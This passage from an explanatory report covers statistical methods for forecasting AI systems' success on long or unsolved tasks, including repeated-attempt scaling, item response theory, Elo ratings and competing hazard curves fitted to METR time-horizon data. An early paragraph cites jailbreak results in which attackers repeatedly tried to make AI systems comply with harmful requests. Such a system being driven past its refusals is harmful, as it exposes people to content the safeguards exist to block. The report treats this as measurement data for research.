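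They tested the theory on two existing sets of results. In one, the Pythia family of language models attempted 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. In the other, attackers tried to get several AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests they were supposed to refuse. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts, as the theory requires. In most cases, the distribution of single-attempt success rates also had a tail near zero that resembled a power law, and the exponent estimated from that tail agreed with the one fitted directly to the overall curve. The agreement was closer for the mathematics problems than for the attacks.

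Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attackers eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no tail of extremely hard cases, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. The explanation is more convincing because it accounts for this exception as well as the usual pattern. Still, agreement between two estimates from the same data is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that power laws may be common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because striking patterns attract more attention, so a new pool of problems may have a different tail.

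### Predicting many attempts from few

Three of the same researchers later tried to forecast success over many attempts from a small sample. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, first criticised the common method of fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and the power law may appear only after more attempts than the sample contains. Some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%. The method Schaeffer and colleagues used to fit the distribution was better, but consistently underestimated success over many attempts.

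Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model directly to the number of wins and attempts on each problem. They make each new attempt on a problem with the fewest wins so far, because nearly all the uncertainty about success over large numbers of attempts comes from the hardest problems. They tested this method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, each with 10,000 recorded attempts. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted the success rate within up to 1,000 attempts, and their predictions were closer to the recorded results than those of older methods. The method assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so its forecasts don't apply to a solver that learns from its failures. Even 10,000 attempts are too few to reliably measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and the hardest problems may have rates that low.

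Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, predicted a language model's chance of success on each MATH question from the question's text, which a forecaster has in advance. They then used the beta-binomial model to account for differences in difficulty that the text didn't reveal. This adjustment brought their forecasts closer to the observed results, though they only checked it for up to ten attempts per question.

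All these forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Singh and Singh showed that if a tester makes n attempts at each problem, the results determine the average failure rate within up to n attempts, but generally not beyond that, even if the tester adds more problems. The ten four-hour tasks in the running example had one attempt each. Even if the 50% success rate is exact, the chance of solving a new four-hour task within two attempts could be anywhere from 50%, if the solver either always or never solves each task, to 75%, if all the tasks are alike. Within ten attempts, the range is 50% to 99.9%.

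Singh and Singh also measured the problem on Brown and colleagues' data, which include 10,000 attempts per question. They calculated what a tester could infer from 16 attempts at each question if there were no sampling error. For Llama 3 70B on MATH, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, while the rate calculated from the recorded attempts was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per question, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. Narrowing the range therefore required more attempts at each question rather than more questions.

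The beta-binomial model's estimates were sometimes poor even with 64 attempts. On MATH it predicted a failure rate of 4.3%, which was somewhat too high. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it predicted 0.001%, but the actual rate was about 0.2%. One question caused the GSM8K error. The language model solved it in 13 of 10,000 attempts but had a success rate above 20% on each of the other 126 questions. A smooth curve fitted to those 126 assigns almost no probability to such a hard question, yet this question accounted for nearly all the failures that remained after 1,000 attempts.

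## Placing tasks and solvers on a scale of difficulty

Repeated attempts can show how much the ten four-hour tasks differ, but not how a task outside that pool compares with them. To forecast the 64-hour target, the forecaster needs one scale that includes the solver, the twenty tasks and the target. Educational testers faced a similar problem when they needed to compare the marks of students who sat different exams. Their solution is item response theory, which uses a table of which students answered which questions correctly.

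### The one-parameter model

The simplest version of the theory, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each solver an ability and each task a difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 88% if by two and 95% if by three. The gap between ability and difficulty is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

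In the running example, an 80% success rate on one-hour tasks means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The odds on four-hour tasks are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. If we set the solver's ability at 0, the four-hour tasks have a difficulty of 0 and the one-hour tasks have a difficulty of −1.39. This is a simplification, because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult.

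One attempt per task by one solver can't place the tasks individually. For that, a forecaster needs a table with a row for each solver, a column for each task, and a 1 or a 0 for each outcome. The fit then takes four steps:

1. Start with a guess for every ability and difficulty.
2. Use the formula to calculate the chance of each outcome in the table, and multiply these chances together to get the likelihood of the whole table.
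3. Raise the ability of any solver that won more often than the formula predicts, and lower the difficulty of any task that solvers completed more often than it predicts.
4. Repeat until the predicted number of wins matches the actual number for every solver and every task. The likelihood is then at its maximum.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted chance of success. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) sets the average ability to zero.

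The model can compare tasks fairly even when solvers differ in strength. Suppose 30 solvers each completed exactly one of two tasks, A and B, and 24 of them completed A. For any one solver, the odds of completing only A rather than only B are exp(difficulty of B − difficulty of A), because the solver's ability cancels out. Odds of 24 to 6 therefore place B about 1.39 units above A in difficulty, whether the 30 solvers were strong or weak. Raw pass rates depend on who tried each task, so a hard task can have a high pass rate if only strong solvers tried it.

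The table can also have many gaps. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had outcomes for only 51% of the pairs of AI systems and tasks in *BRIDGE*. When they deleted half of those outcomes and refitted the model, the new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. Rows with very few attempts are riskier. Krsteski and Meyer explain that an error in a solver's estimated ability can push the estimated difficulty of the tasks it tried in the opposite direction. They reduce this problem by starting from a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and averaging over plausible values.

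### Tasks that separate solvers more sharply

The one-parameter model assumes that an extra unit of ability helps equally on every task. A second parameter, called discrimination, removes this assumption:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A task with high discrimination separates solvers just above its difficulty from those just below it. At zero discrimination, every solver has the same chance, so the outcome reveals nothing about ability. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The formula turns those figures into very different chances:

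| Solver's ability relative to the task's difficulty | Discrimination 3.92 | Discrimination 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit above | 88% | 63% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Half a unit below | 12% | 37% |
| Two units below | 0.04% | 10% |

Some of the difference between the two sets may come from noisy scoring, because a language model marked the GDPval answers without seeing an expert's solution. When a task is far above the solver's ability, an error in the task's estimated discrimination can matter as much as an error in its estimated difficulty. If no solver has attempted the task, there are no outcomes from which to estimate either value.

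### The same model in chess

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, predicts contests between two players. It gives each player a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is

strength of A/(strength of A + strength of B)

An attempt at a task can be treated as a game between the solver and the task, where the solver's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the solver's strength is exp(ability) and the task's is exp(difficulty), dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(ability) gives Rasch's formula.

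Chess ratings use the same curve with a different unit. In the common version of Arpad Elo's system, a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. One unit of ability in Rasch's model equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points. If the solver in the running example is rated 1500, the four-hour tasks are also rated 1500 and the one-hour tasks about 1259.

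Elo's system updates ratings after each game without refitting the whole table. It adds K × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating, where the constant K controls the size of the change. With K = 20, the solver would gain 4 points for completing a one-hour task and lose 16 for failing it. Chess websites rate puzzles in a similar way, by treating each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle.

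Ratings are comparable only if a chain of games connects the players. If two chess clubs never play each other, a rating of 1500 in one may reflect a different level of skill from a 1500 in the other. A target that nobody has attempted similarly has no results connecting it to the rest of the scale.

### Why outcomes can't place an unsolved task

If every attempt at a task fails, the results give a rough lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. Suppose five solvers with an ability of 0 all fail at the same task. In the one-parameter model, the chance of five failures is 0.1% if the task's difficulty is −1, 3% if it is 0, 78% if it is 3 and 97% if it is 5. The chance keeps rising towards 100% as the assumed difficulty rises, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difficulty is infinite. The five failures are good evidence that the task isn't easy, but they don't show whether it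 is hard or impossible.

A prior makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends mostly on the prior's width. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty after five failures is 1.2, and another solver with an ability of 0 would have a 24% chance of solving the task. Widening the standard deviation to 3 raises the estimated difficulty to 2.7 and lowers the chance to 6%.

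Liu and colleagues left out every hacking challenge in Cybench that none of their AI systems had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the tasks that most resemble a target far beyond the record. To place such a target on the difficulty scale, a forecaster has to use information other than wins and losses, such as the time a skilled human takes, an expert's judgement or features of the task.

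### Human time

In the running example, going from one hour to four hours is two doublings of human time and adds 1.39 units of difficulty, or 0.69 per doubling. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from 2025, gives a similar average of roughly 0.6 for METR's own tasks. If each of the next four doublings also adds 0.69, the 64-hour target is 2.77 units above the solver, which then has about a 6% chance of success. If the estimate of human time is off by a factor of two, the chance is instead 11% (if the task really takes 32 hours) or 3% (if it takes 128).

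BRIDGE tested how closely human time follows difficulty for AI systems. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with their human times. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues could then estimate human times for the other benchmarks from the AI systems' results alone.

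These estimates were checked on two benchmarks. On Cybench, where human competitors' fastest times are known, 92% of the estimates were between half and double the actual time, but they accounted for only 45% of the variation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs and feature requests, the estimates rose across four bands of human time, from under 15 minutes to over four hours.

Both checks used tasks that AI systems had already attempted, and the Cybench check used only tasks that at least one system had solved. Neither check therefore tested BRIDGE on tasks harder than those it was fitted to. BRIDGE estimated that some SWE-bench tasks would take humans up to 64 hours, and that most medal-winning performances in a set of machine-learning competitions would take between 4 and 64 hours. These long estimates remain unchecked because nobody had exact human times for those tasks.

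BRIDGE predicts human time from difficulty, but the forecaster knows that the target takes 64 hours and needs to estimate its difficulty. Inverting BRIDGE's line would exaggerate the gap in difficulty between four-hour and 64-hour tasks by about a quarter, because difficulty doesn't explain 19% of the variation in human time. The forecaster should instead fit a line that predicts difficulty from human time.

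The relation between difficulty and human time may be weaker outside METR's tasks. Krsteski and Meyer compared the two for 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and found a rank correlation of only about 0.42. A likely reason is that METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours. In a narrower range, differences unrelated to time have more influence on how tasks rank by difficulty.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty even for people. In *Measuring Difficulty of Introductory Programming Tasks*, Effenberger, Čechák and Pelánek compared how long students took on each exercise with how many failed it. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 across four sets of exercises. Some tasks take a long time but nearly everyone finishes them, while others are quick for those who see the trick and impossible for the rest.

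Times from only successful attempts leave out these failures. For one set of computer tasks, METR corrected for this by dividing human times by people's 72% success rate, so a ten-minute task counted as nearly 14 minutes. For a conjecture that nobody has proved, the success rate so far is zero, so the corrected time is infinite. Human time can place a long software project on the scale if someone could be paid to do it, but for an open research problem it is only a guess about how long a solution would take.

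### Expert judgement

An expert can place a target by comparing it with tasks already on the scale, for example by judging it harder than a particular 16-hour task. A forecaster can test the expert first by mixing in tasks with known positions and checking how far off the answers are. The test should include the hardest known tasks, since accuracy on one-hour tasks may not carry over to 64-hour ones.

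Liu and colleagues tried a low-cost version of this method by asking two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate human times from task descriptions. On Cybench, the models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates fell in a narrow range and barely separated the longer tasks. This narrowing is especially harmful when the target is much harder than the familiar tasks, because it would place the target too close to them.

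Prices also reflect human judgements of difficulty, but they can depend on a client's budget or urgency too. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, METR found no significant relation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1 model.

### Features of the task

If people can often see that a problem looks hard, a statistical model may be able to learn which features make it hard. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this on four coding benchmarks. They first fitted the one-parameter model to get a difficulty for each task, then trained a linear formula to predict that difficulty from the task's materials:

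predicted difficulty = constant + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Some features were a language model's ratings of the task, such as how easily a solver could verify its answer or how much specialist knowledge it needed. Others were numerical summaries of the text of the task materials, which included the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution. Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into one number for the AI model and another for its harness, and added the two. This let them forecast results for combinations of model and harness they had never seen.

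They measured accuracy with AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On unseen tasks from a familiar benchmark, the full method scored between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate.

A harder test left a whole benchmark out of the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which is more challenging than SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.70, depending on the features. On GSO, a very hard set of tasks about making programs faster, it was between 0.72 and 0.74. Item response models fitted with access to the outcomes scored about 0.91 on both. Of the three 2026 projects, this one came closest to testing predictions on harder tasks, but it isn't a clean test, because the training data included GSO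 when SWE-bench Pro was left out, and vice versa.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the method got the new benchmark's overall level of difficulty right. If every predicted difficulty on GSO had been three units too low, the forecasts would have been far too optimistic, but their order and the AUC would have been the same. For the 64-hour target, the forecaster most needs to know the overall level of difficulty.

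Krsteski and Meyer found another weakness in AUC. In their data, a model that gave every task the same difficulty had an AUC of 0.715, because better agents succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though this model can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

They therefore measured whether predicted and actual difficulties had the same order within each benchmark. Their data covered 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including mathematics, web browsing and office work. The features included the length of the task's text and the uncertainty in several small language models' predictions of each successive word in a written analysis of the task. The rank correlation was 0.40 for unseen tasks when the training data included similar ones, and 0.23 for a benchmark that was not in the training data. Using text length alone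 gave a correlation of about 0.10 on unseen benchmarks.

These results are useful for sorting draft exam questions but too weak to estimate the difficulty of a single, much harder task. Krsteski and Meyer chose the unseen tasks at random or by benchmark, not by difficulty, so they didn't test whether a method fitted to easy tasks works on harder ones. They also rescaled difficulty within each benchmark, which removed any information about which benchmarks were harder. A direct test would be to hide the hardest fifth of the tasks, fit the method to the rest, and check whether its predictions for the hidden tasks have the right order and the right values.

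Difficulty estimates based on outcomes can also reflect defects in the tasks. Auditors had flagged one SWE-bench Verified task for missing information. Its success rate was 9%, and Krsteski and Meyer's method had predicted that it would be much easier. The auditors had discussed another task as a case of contamination, meaning that an AI system may have seen the answer in training. Its success rate was 72%, and it was easier than the method had predicted. A method trained on such estimates partly learns to predict broken tests and leaked answers.

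A forecaster with an unsolved target also lacks many of the best features, because they come from a known solution. When Ge and colleagues gave the language model only the problem statement to rate, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.77 to 0.71 on GSO. In one set of exercises, Effenberger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between difficulty for students and a simple measure of complexity, but that measure included the number of lines in the solution. The measure's largest errors included puzzles with simple ingredients whose correct sequence of steps was hard to find.

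A theoretical definition of difficulty has the same limitation. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by its simplest acceptable solution. In one version, difficulty is the length of the solution in bits plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run, so each extra unit roughly doubles the work of a blind search through all programs. Among letter puzzles, continuing "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9, and harder series reach 14. People's results on these puzzles correlated with the measure. The measure doesn't depend on who has tried the task, but nobody can calculate it without a solution.

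### More than one kind of difficulty

All these methods put each task at one point on one scale. The objection is that a solver may be strong in one skill and weak in another, so the same task can be easy for one solver and hard for another of equal overall ability. Two solvers could each have won half their tasks, one by succeeding at programming and the other at visual work. A single ability score would give both the same chance of success on a new programming project.

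METR found large differences of this kind when it compared nine benchmarks in 2025. The best AI systems had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. In visual computer use, such as clicking through ordinary applications, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the solver in the running example had a similar gap, its four-hour horizon in programming would correspond to two to six minutes in computer use. These figures are from March 2025 and AI systems have improved since, but they show that a solver's record in one domain can be a very poor guide to its performance in another.

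The gap doesn't match what people find hard. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined, though they are rarely a problem for people. If the 64-hour project includes this type of work, the forecaster needs a separate record for it, because one weak skill can make the whole project fail.

Longer tasks aren't always harder either. On questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that the model's score would fall below 50% only for videos over 1,000 minutes. This is probably because answering a question about a longer video doesn't require more steps. METR also ran a model on a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant, and the length of the relevant parts had little or no effect on the model's score.

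METR tests whether a time horizon makes sense by measuring how much the odds of failure rise when human time doubles. In the running example, the odds also double. METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if the odds rise by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half of the AI systems. A forecaster can apply the same check before using human time to place a target on the difficulty scale.

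Even within METR's software tasks, some are much easier or harder for AI systems than their length suggests. In a 2026 attempt to explain these mismatches, GPT-5.4 graded the tasks on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether a solver could easily check its progress or needed a new idea. Almost none of the features were clearly related to the mismatches. The only one with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether known approaches were enough, and that effect was barely significant on just one of three measures. The grades may have been too crude, and the tasks may have been too alike, since nearly all are scored automatically.

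A related proposal is to track several features of each task, including its labour cost, its value and how much human help an AI system needs. Forecasters could then look for the kinds of task that their existing measures explain poorly. The combined cost of human and AI labour is an attractive measure of difficulty because people increasingly use AI tools on long projects, which makes it hard to time them working without AI. But AI labour gets cheaper, so the cost of the same task falls over time. Describing difficulty with a list of eight numbers also loses the rough sense people have of what a 64-hour project is like.

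### How much a single scale predicts

Despite that objection, one number per solver and one per task account for a large share of the outcomes. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, the one-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.937 across all 17 benchmarks, far above the 0.715 from agents' abilities alone. The 0.937 overstates the model's predictive accuracy because its difficulty estimates came from the same outcomes it was tested on.

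Ge and colleagues ran a fairer test on agents left out of the fit, though each agent's AI model and harness had appeared in it separately. The AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on a set of command-line tasks, close to the 0.95 and 0.94 of a model fitted to all the data. Both benchmarks consist of computing tasks, so the objection still stands for more distant domains. But the results suggest that when the target is the same kind of task as those in the record, the bigger problem is placing it on the scale. The one-scale model predicted a new agent's results well when the tasks' difficulties came from other agents' outcomes, but its AUC fell to about 0.7 when it had to infer difficulties from the features of an unseen benchmark.

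## Choosing the curve that extends beyond the tested range

The 6% estimate for the 64-hour target assumes that the odds of failure double with each doubling of task length, including the four doublings beyond the longest task the solver has tried. Other assumptions fit the twenty outcomes about as well but lead to very different forecasts. Researchers working with METR's data have tried to choose between them by asking what makes a long task hard, and three of their answers each lead to a different success curve.

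### Constant hazard: every step must succeed

The simplest answer comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He treats a long task as a chain of short steps and assumes that failing any step fails the whole task. If the solver has a chance p of getting through each step, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. A task that is twice as long has twice as many steps, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. If h is the length at which the solver succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length t is

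P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. In the running example, h is four hours, so the chance of success is 84% at one hour and 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.0015%, at 64 hours. The hazard rate is constant, so the solver has a 16% chance of a fatal mistake in every human hour of work.

The steps can differ in length. The formula only requires that the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends on its total length, so a one-hour task can count as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. This also explains why a system that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

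Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 results for AI systems roughly as well as METR's own curve, though it has one parameter instead of two. It predicts that a system's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The curve could also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles both.

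The constant hazard model didn't fit people as well. METR's human testers succeeded at about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

### The Weibull curve: the hazard changes along the way

Gus Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard would stay constant, because it rarely does in other fields. People, for example, have a relatively high risk of death in infancy, then a long period of low risk, then a rising risk in old age. He replaced Ord's curve with the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

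P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so a solver that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

Suppose k is 0.6 in the running example. The solver then has a 26% chance of failing in the first hour, 9% in the fifth hour if it gets that far, and 3% in the 64th if it gets that far. Its chance of completing a task is 74% at one hour and 2.6% at 64 hours. The 64-hour forecast is about 1,700 times as high as with a constant hazard, although both curves give 50% at four hours.

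### The log-logistic curve: the hardest step decides

Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, started from a different observation. A longer task has more steps, so it is also more likely to contain an unusually hard one. He approximated the difficulty of the whole task by the difficulty of its hardest step, and derived the success curve as follows:

1. Give the task a number n_T, which grows in proportion to its length, and give the solver a number n_M, which represents its ability.
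2. Draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the solver, all from the same continuous distribution. The largest of the task's numbers represents its hardest step.
3. The solver succeeds if its largest number is higher than the task's largest number.
4. All n_M + n_T numbers are equally likely to be the highest, and n_M of them belong to the solver. The chance of success is therefore n_M/(n_M + n_T).

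This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with n_M and n_T as the two strengths. If the solver's number equals that of a four-hour task, the chance of success on a task of t hours is 4/(4 + t). This gives 80% at one hour and 5.9% (4/68) at 64 hours. Doubling the solver's number would raise its chance on a four-hour task from 50% to 67%.

Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is a logistic curve when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of task length. METR uses the same family of curves but allows the slope to vary:

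P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Hilton's argument predicts a slope b of 1. With that slope, the hazard falls as the task goes on, from a 20% chance of failure in the first hour to 1.5% in the 64th.

Neither Ord's model nor Hilton's is fully realistic. Hilton points out that solvers can recover from small mistakes, which Ord's constant-hazard curve leaves out, and that they can fail on steps easier than the hardest one, which Hilton's own model leaves out. Ord replied that a more natural model would give the solver a series of steps of varying difficulty, all of which it must pass. Ord's model would then be the special case in which all the steps are equally hard, and the other extreme would be a task that depends entirely on its hardest step.

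### Three forecasts from the same record

| Curve | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 50% | 6.3% | 0.0015% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |

The twenty outcomes can't distinguish between these curves, even though their forecasts at 64 hours differ by a factor of nearly four thousand. All three give a 50% chance of success at four hours, so only the eight wins in ten one-hour tasks can favour one over another. That result is only 6% more probable under the log-logistic curve than under constant hazard, and 11% more probable than under the Weibull curve.

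Curves that fit the record perfectly can still give very different forecasts. The log-logistic curve, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.82, and a Cauchy curve, which has very thick tails, all pass exactly through 80% at one hour and 50% at four. All three assign the same probability to the record, but at 64 hours the Weibull curve gives 0.12% and the Cauchy curve gives 11%, about 90 times as much.

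The slope is also uncertain within a single family of curves. Fitting a log-logistic curve to the twenty outcomes gives a slope of 1, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 2.4. A negative slope would mean the solver does better on longer tasks. With so few attempts, the forecaster has to use data from other solvers to help estimate the curve.

### What other solvers' results show

Hamilton fitted both the Weibull and the logistic curve to METR's results. The Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every AI system and for the human testers, so the hazard appeared to fall for all of them. Newer AI systems had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters showed no clear trend. The human testers' shape parameter was about 0.37, so their hazard fell faster than the AI systems' did.

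These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he explained that he was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every system. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The consistently low values are good evidence against a constant hazard on METR's suite as a whole, but weaker evidence than the number of systems suggests. All the systems attempted the same pool of tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks could have produced the same pattern each time.

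Choosing between the two remaining curves is harder. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI systems and the logistic curve for another seven, while an analysis that pooled the systems slightly favoured the logistic. The curves are nearly identical where success rates are between 20% and 80%, and differ noticeably only on very short or very long tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data don't show which curve is better.

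Ord describes the AI systems' shape parameters as clustered around 0.6, while Hamilton puts those of the leading systems between 0.6 and 0.9. A solver with a 50% chance of success at four hours would have a 2.6% chance at the 64-hour target if the shape is 0.6, but only a 0.02% chance if it is 0.9. With the human shape of 0.37, the chance would be 14%.

The choice of curve also matters for easy tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of an AI system's 99% horizon is about a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. In the running example, the solver has a 99% chance of success on tasks of up to 2.4 minutes under the log-logistic curve, but only up to 12 seconds under the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Testing many very easy tasks could help tell the curves apart, but Hamilton estimates that this would take more than 10,000 tasks where failure rates are around 0.01%. He also warns that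 short tasks may differ in kind from long ones.

Hilton's prediction that the slopes would be 1 was fairly accurate. He calculated them from METR's original fits and found values from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were a little below 1. He suggests that the curves look flatter than they are because human times are noisy measurements of the number of steps. The human slope was 0.56, much further from the prediction.

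If the solver's slope is within the range for AI systems and its 50% horizon is exactly four hours, the log-logistic forecast for the target is between 4% and 12%. This range is much narrower than the one from the solver's own twenty outcomes. But the forecast assumes the log-logistic curve continues to 64 hours, which the agreement between slopes on shorter tasks can't establish.

### What a falling hazard can mean

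A falling hazard suggests that a solver becomes less likely to fail in any given minute the longer it works, perhaps because it notices and repairs its mistakes. Hamilton interprets the human results this way, suggesting that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. A risk concentrated at the start, such as misreading the instructions, would have a similar effect, because short tasks would then have a high failure rate for their length.

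A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard, as Ord pointed out in 2025, even if the solver never recovers from a mistake. Suppose that half of all tasks have a low constant hazard, so the solver completes 80% of them at four hours. The other half have a high constant hazard, and it completes only 20% of those. The combined results are:

| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
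|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 67% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 2.8% | under 0.0000001% | 1.4% |

The average is close to the running example's record at both tested lengths, but at 64 hours it is over 900 times the constant-hazard forecast of 0.0015%. Nearly all the predicted successes at 64 hours come from the easier tasks.

A mixture can reproduce Hilton's curve exactly. If each task has its own constant hazard, and those hazards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.25 per hour, the average success rate at t hours is 4/(4 + t). So the curve alone doesn't prove that the hardest step decides the outcome. The human testers may also have been a mixture, since METR's human curve combines people of different ability.

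The two explanations lead to different forecasts once someone has read the target task. If the solver recovers from mistakes on every kind of task, 2.6% or 5.9% might be reasonable for a typical 64-hour task. In the mixture above, the forecast should be 2.8% if the target looks like one of the easier tasks and practically zero otherwise. Repeated attempts at the same long task would help distinguish the explanations, especially if the testers recorded when each attempt went wrong.

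Cozmin Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found signs that tasks differ in ways length doesn't capture. He started, like Ord, with a task whose steps must all succeed, but allowed the chance of success at each step to depend on the previous ones. The probability of completing the task is the product of these chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ))

Here sᵢ = −ln pᵢ is the surprisal of step i, which is near 0 if success at that step is almost certain and large if success is unlikely. If every step has the same surprisal, total surprisal grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the hazard is constant. Ududec allowed the total to grow as a power of task length, which gives the Weibull curve, and added separate effects for each AI system and each task.

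He wanted to explain a pattern in the errors of METR's logistic fits. Some groups of AI systems tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks tended to be easier or harder than predicted for the same systems. His model removed the correlations between AI systems, but the correlations between tasks remained, and he didn't know why.

### How the analysis changes the curve

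METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much its estimates depend on choices like these. METR looked most closely at Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so the data hardly constrained the far end of the model's curve.

Some of the largest effects on the estimated horizon came from the easiest tasks. A logistic curve that falls steeply near 12 hours predicts almost no failures on tasks of a few minutes. AI systems occasionally fail such tasks, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

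A range of task lengths with no successes can distort the curve in a similar way. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours. METR's fitted curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and was below its observed success rates on tasks from half an hour to two hours. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so a few outcomes had a lot of influence on the curve.

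METR also tried about ten alternatives to its usual fit, including the Weibull and Cauchy curves, a logistic curve capped at 99.5%, and several methods that don't assume a formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about two for the 80% horizon. These differences are small compared with those at 64 hours in the running example because both horizons are within the tested range.

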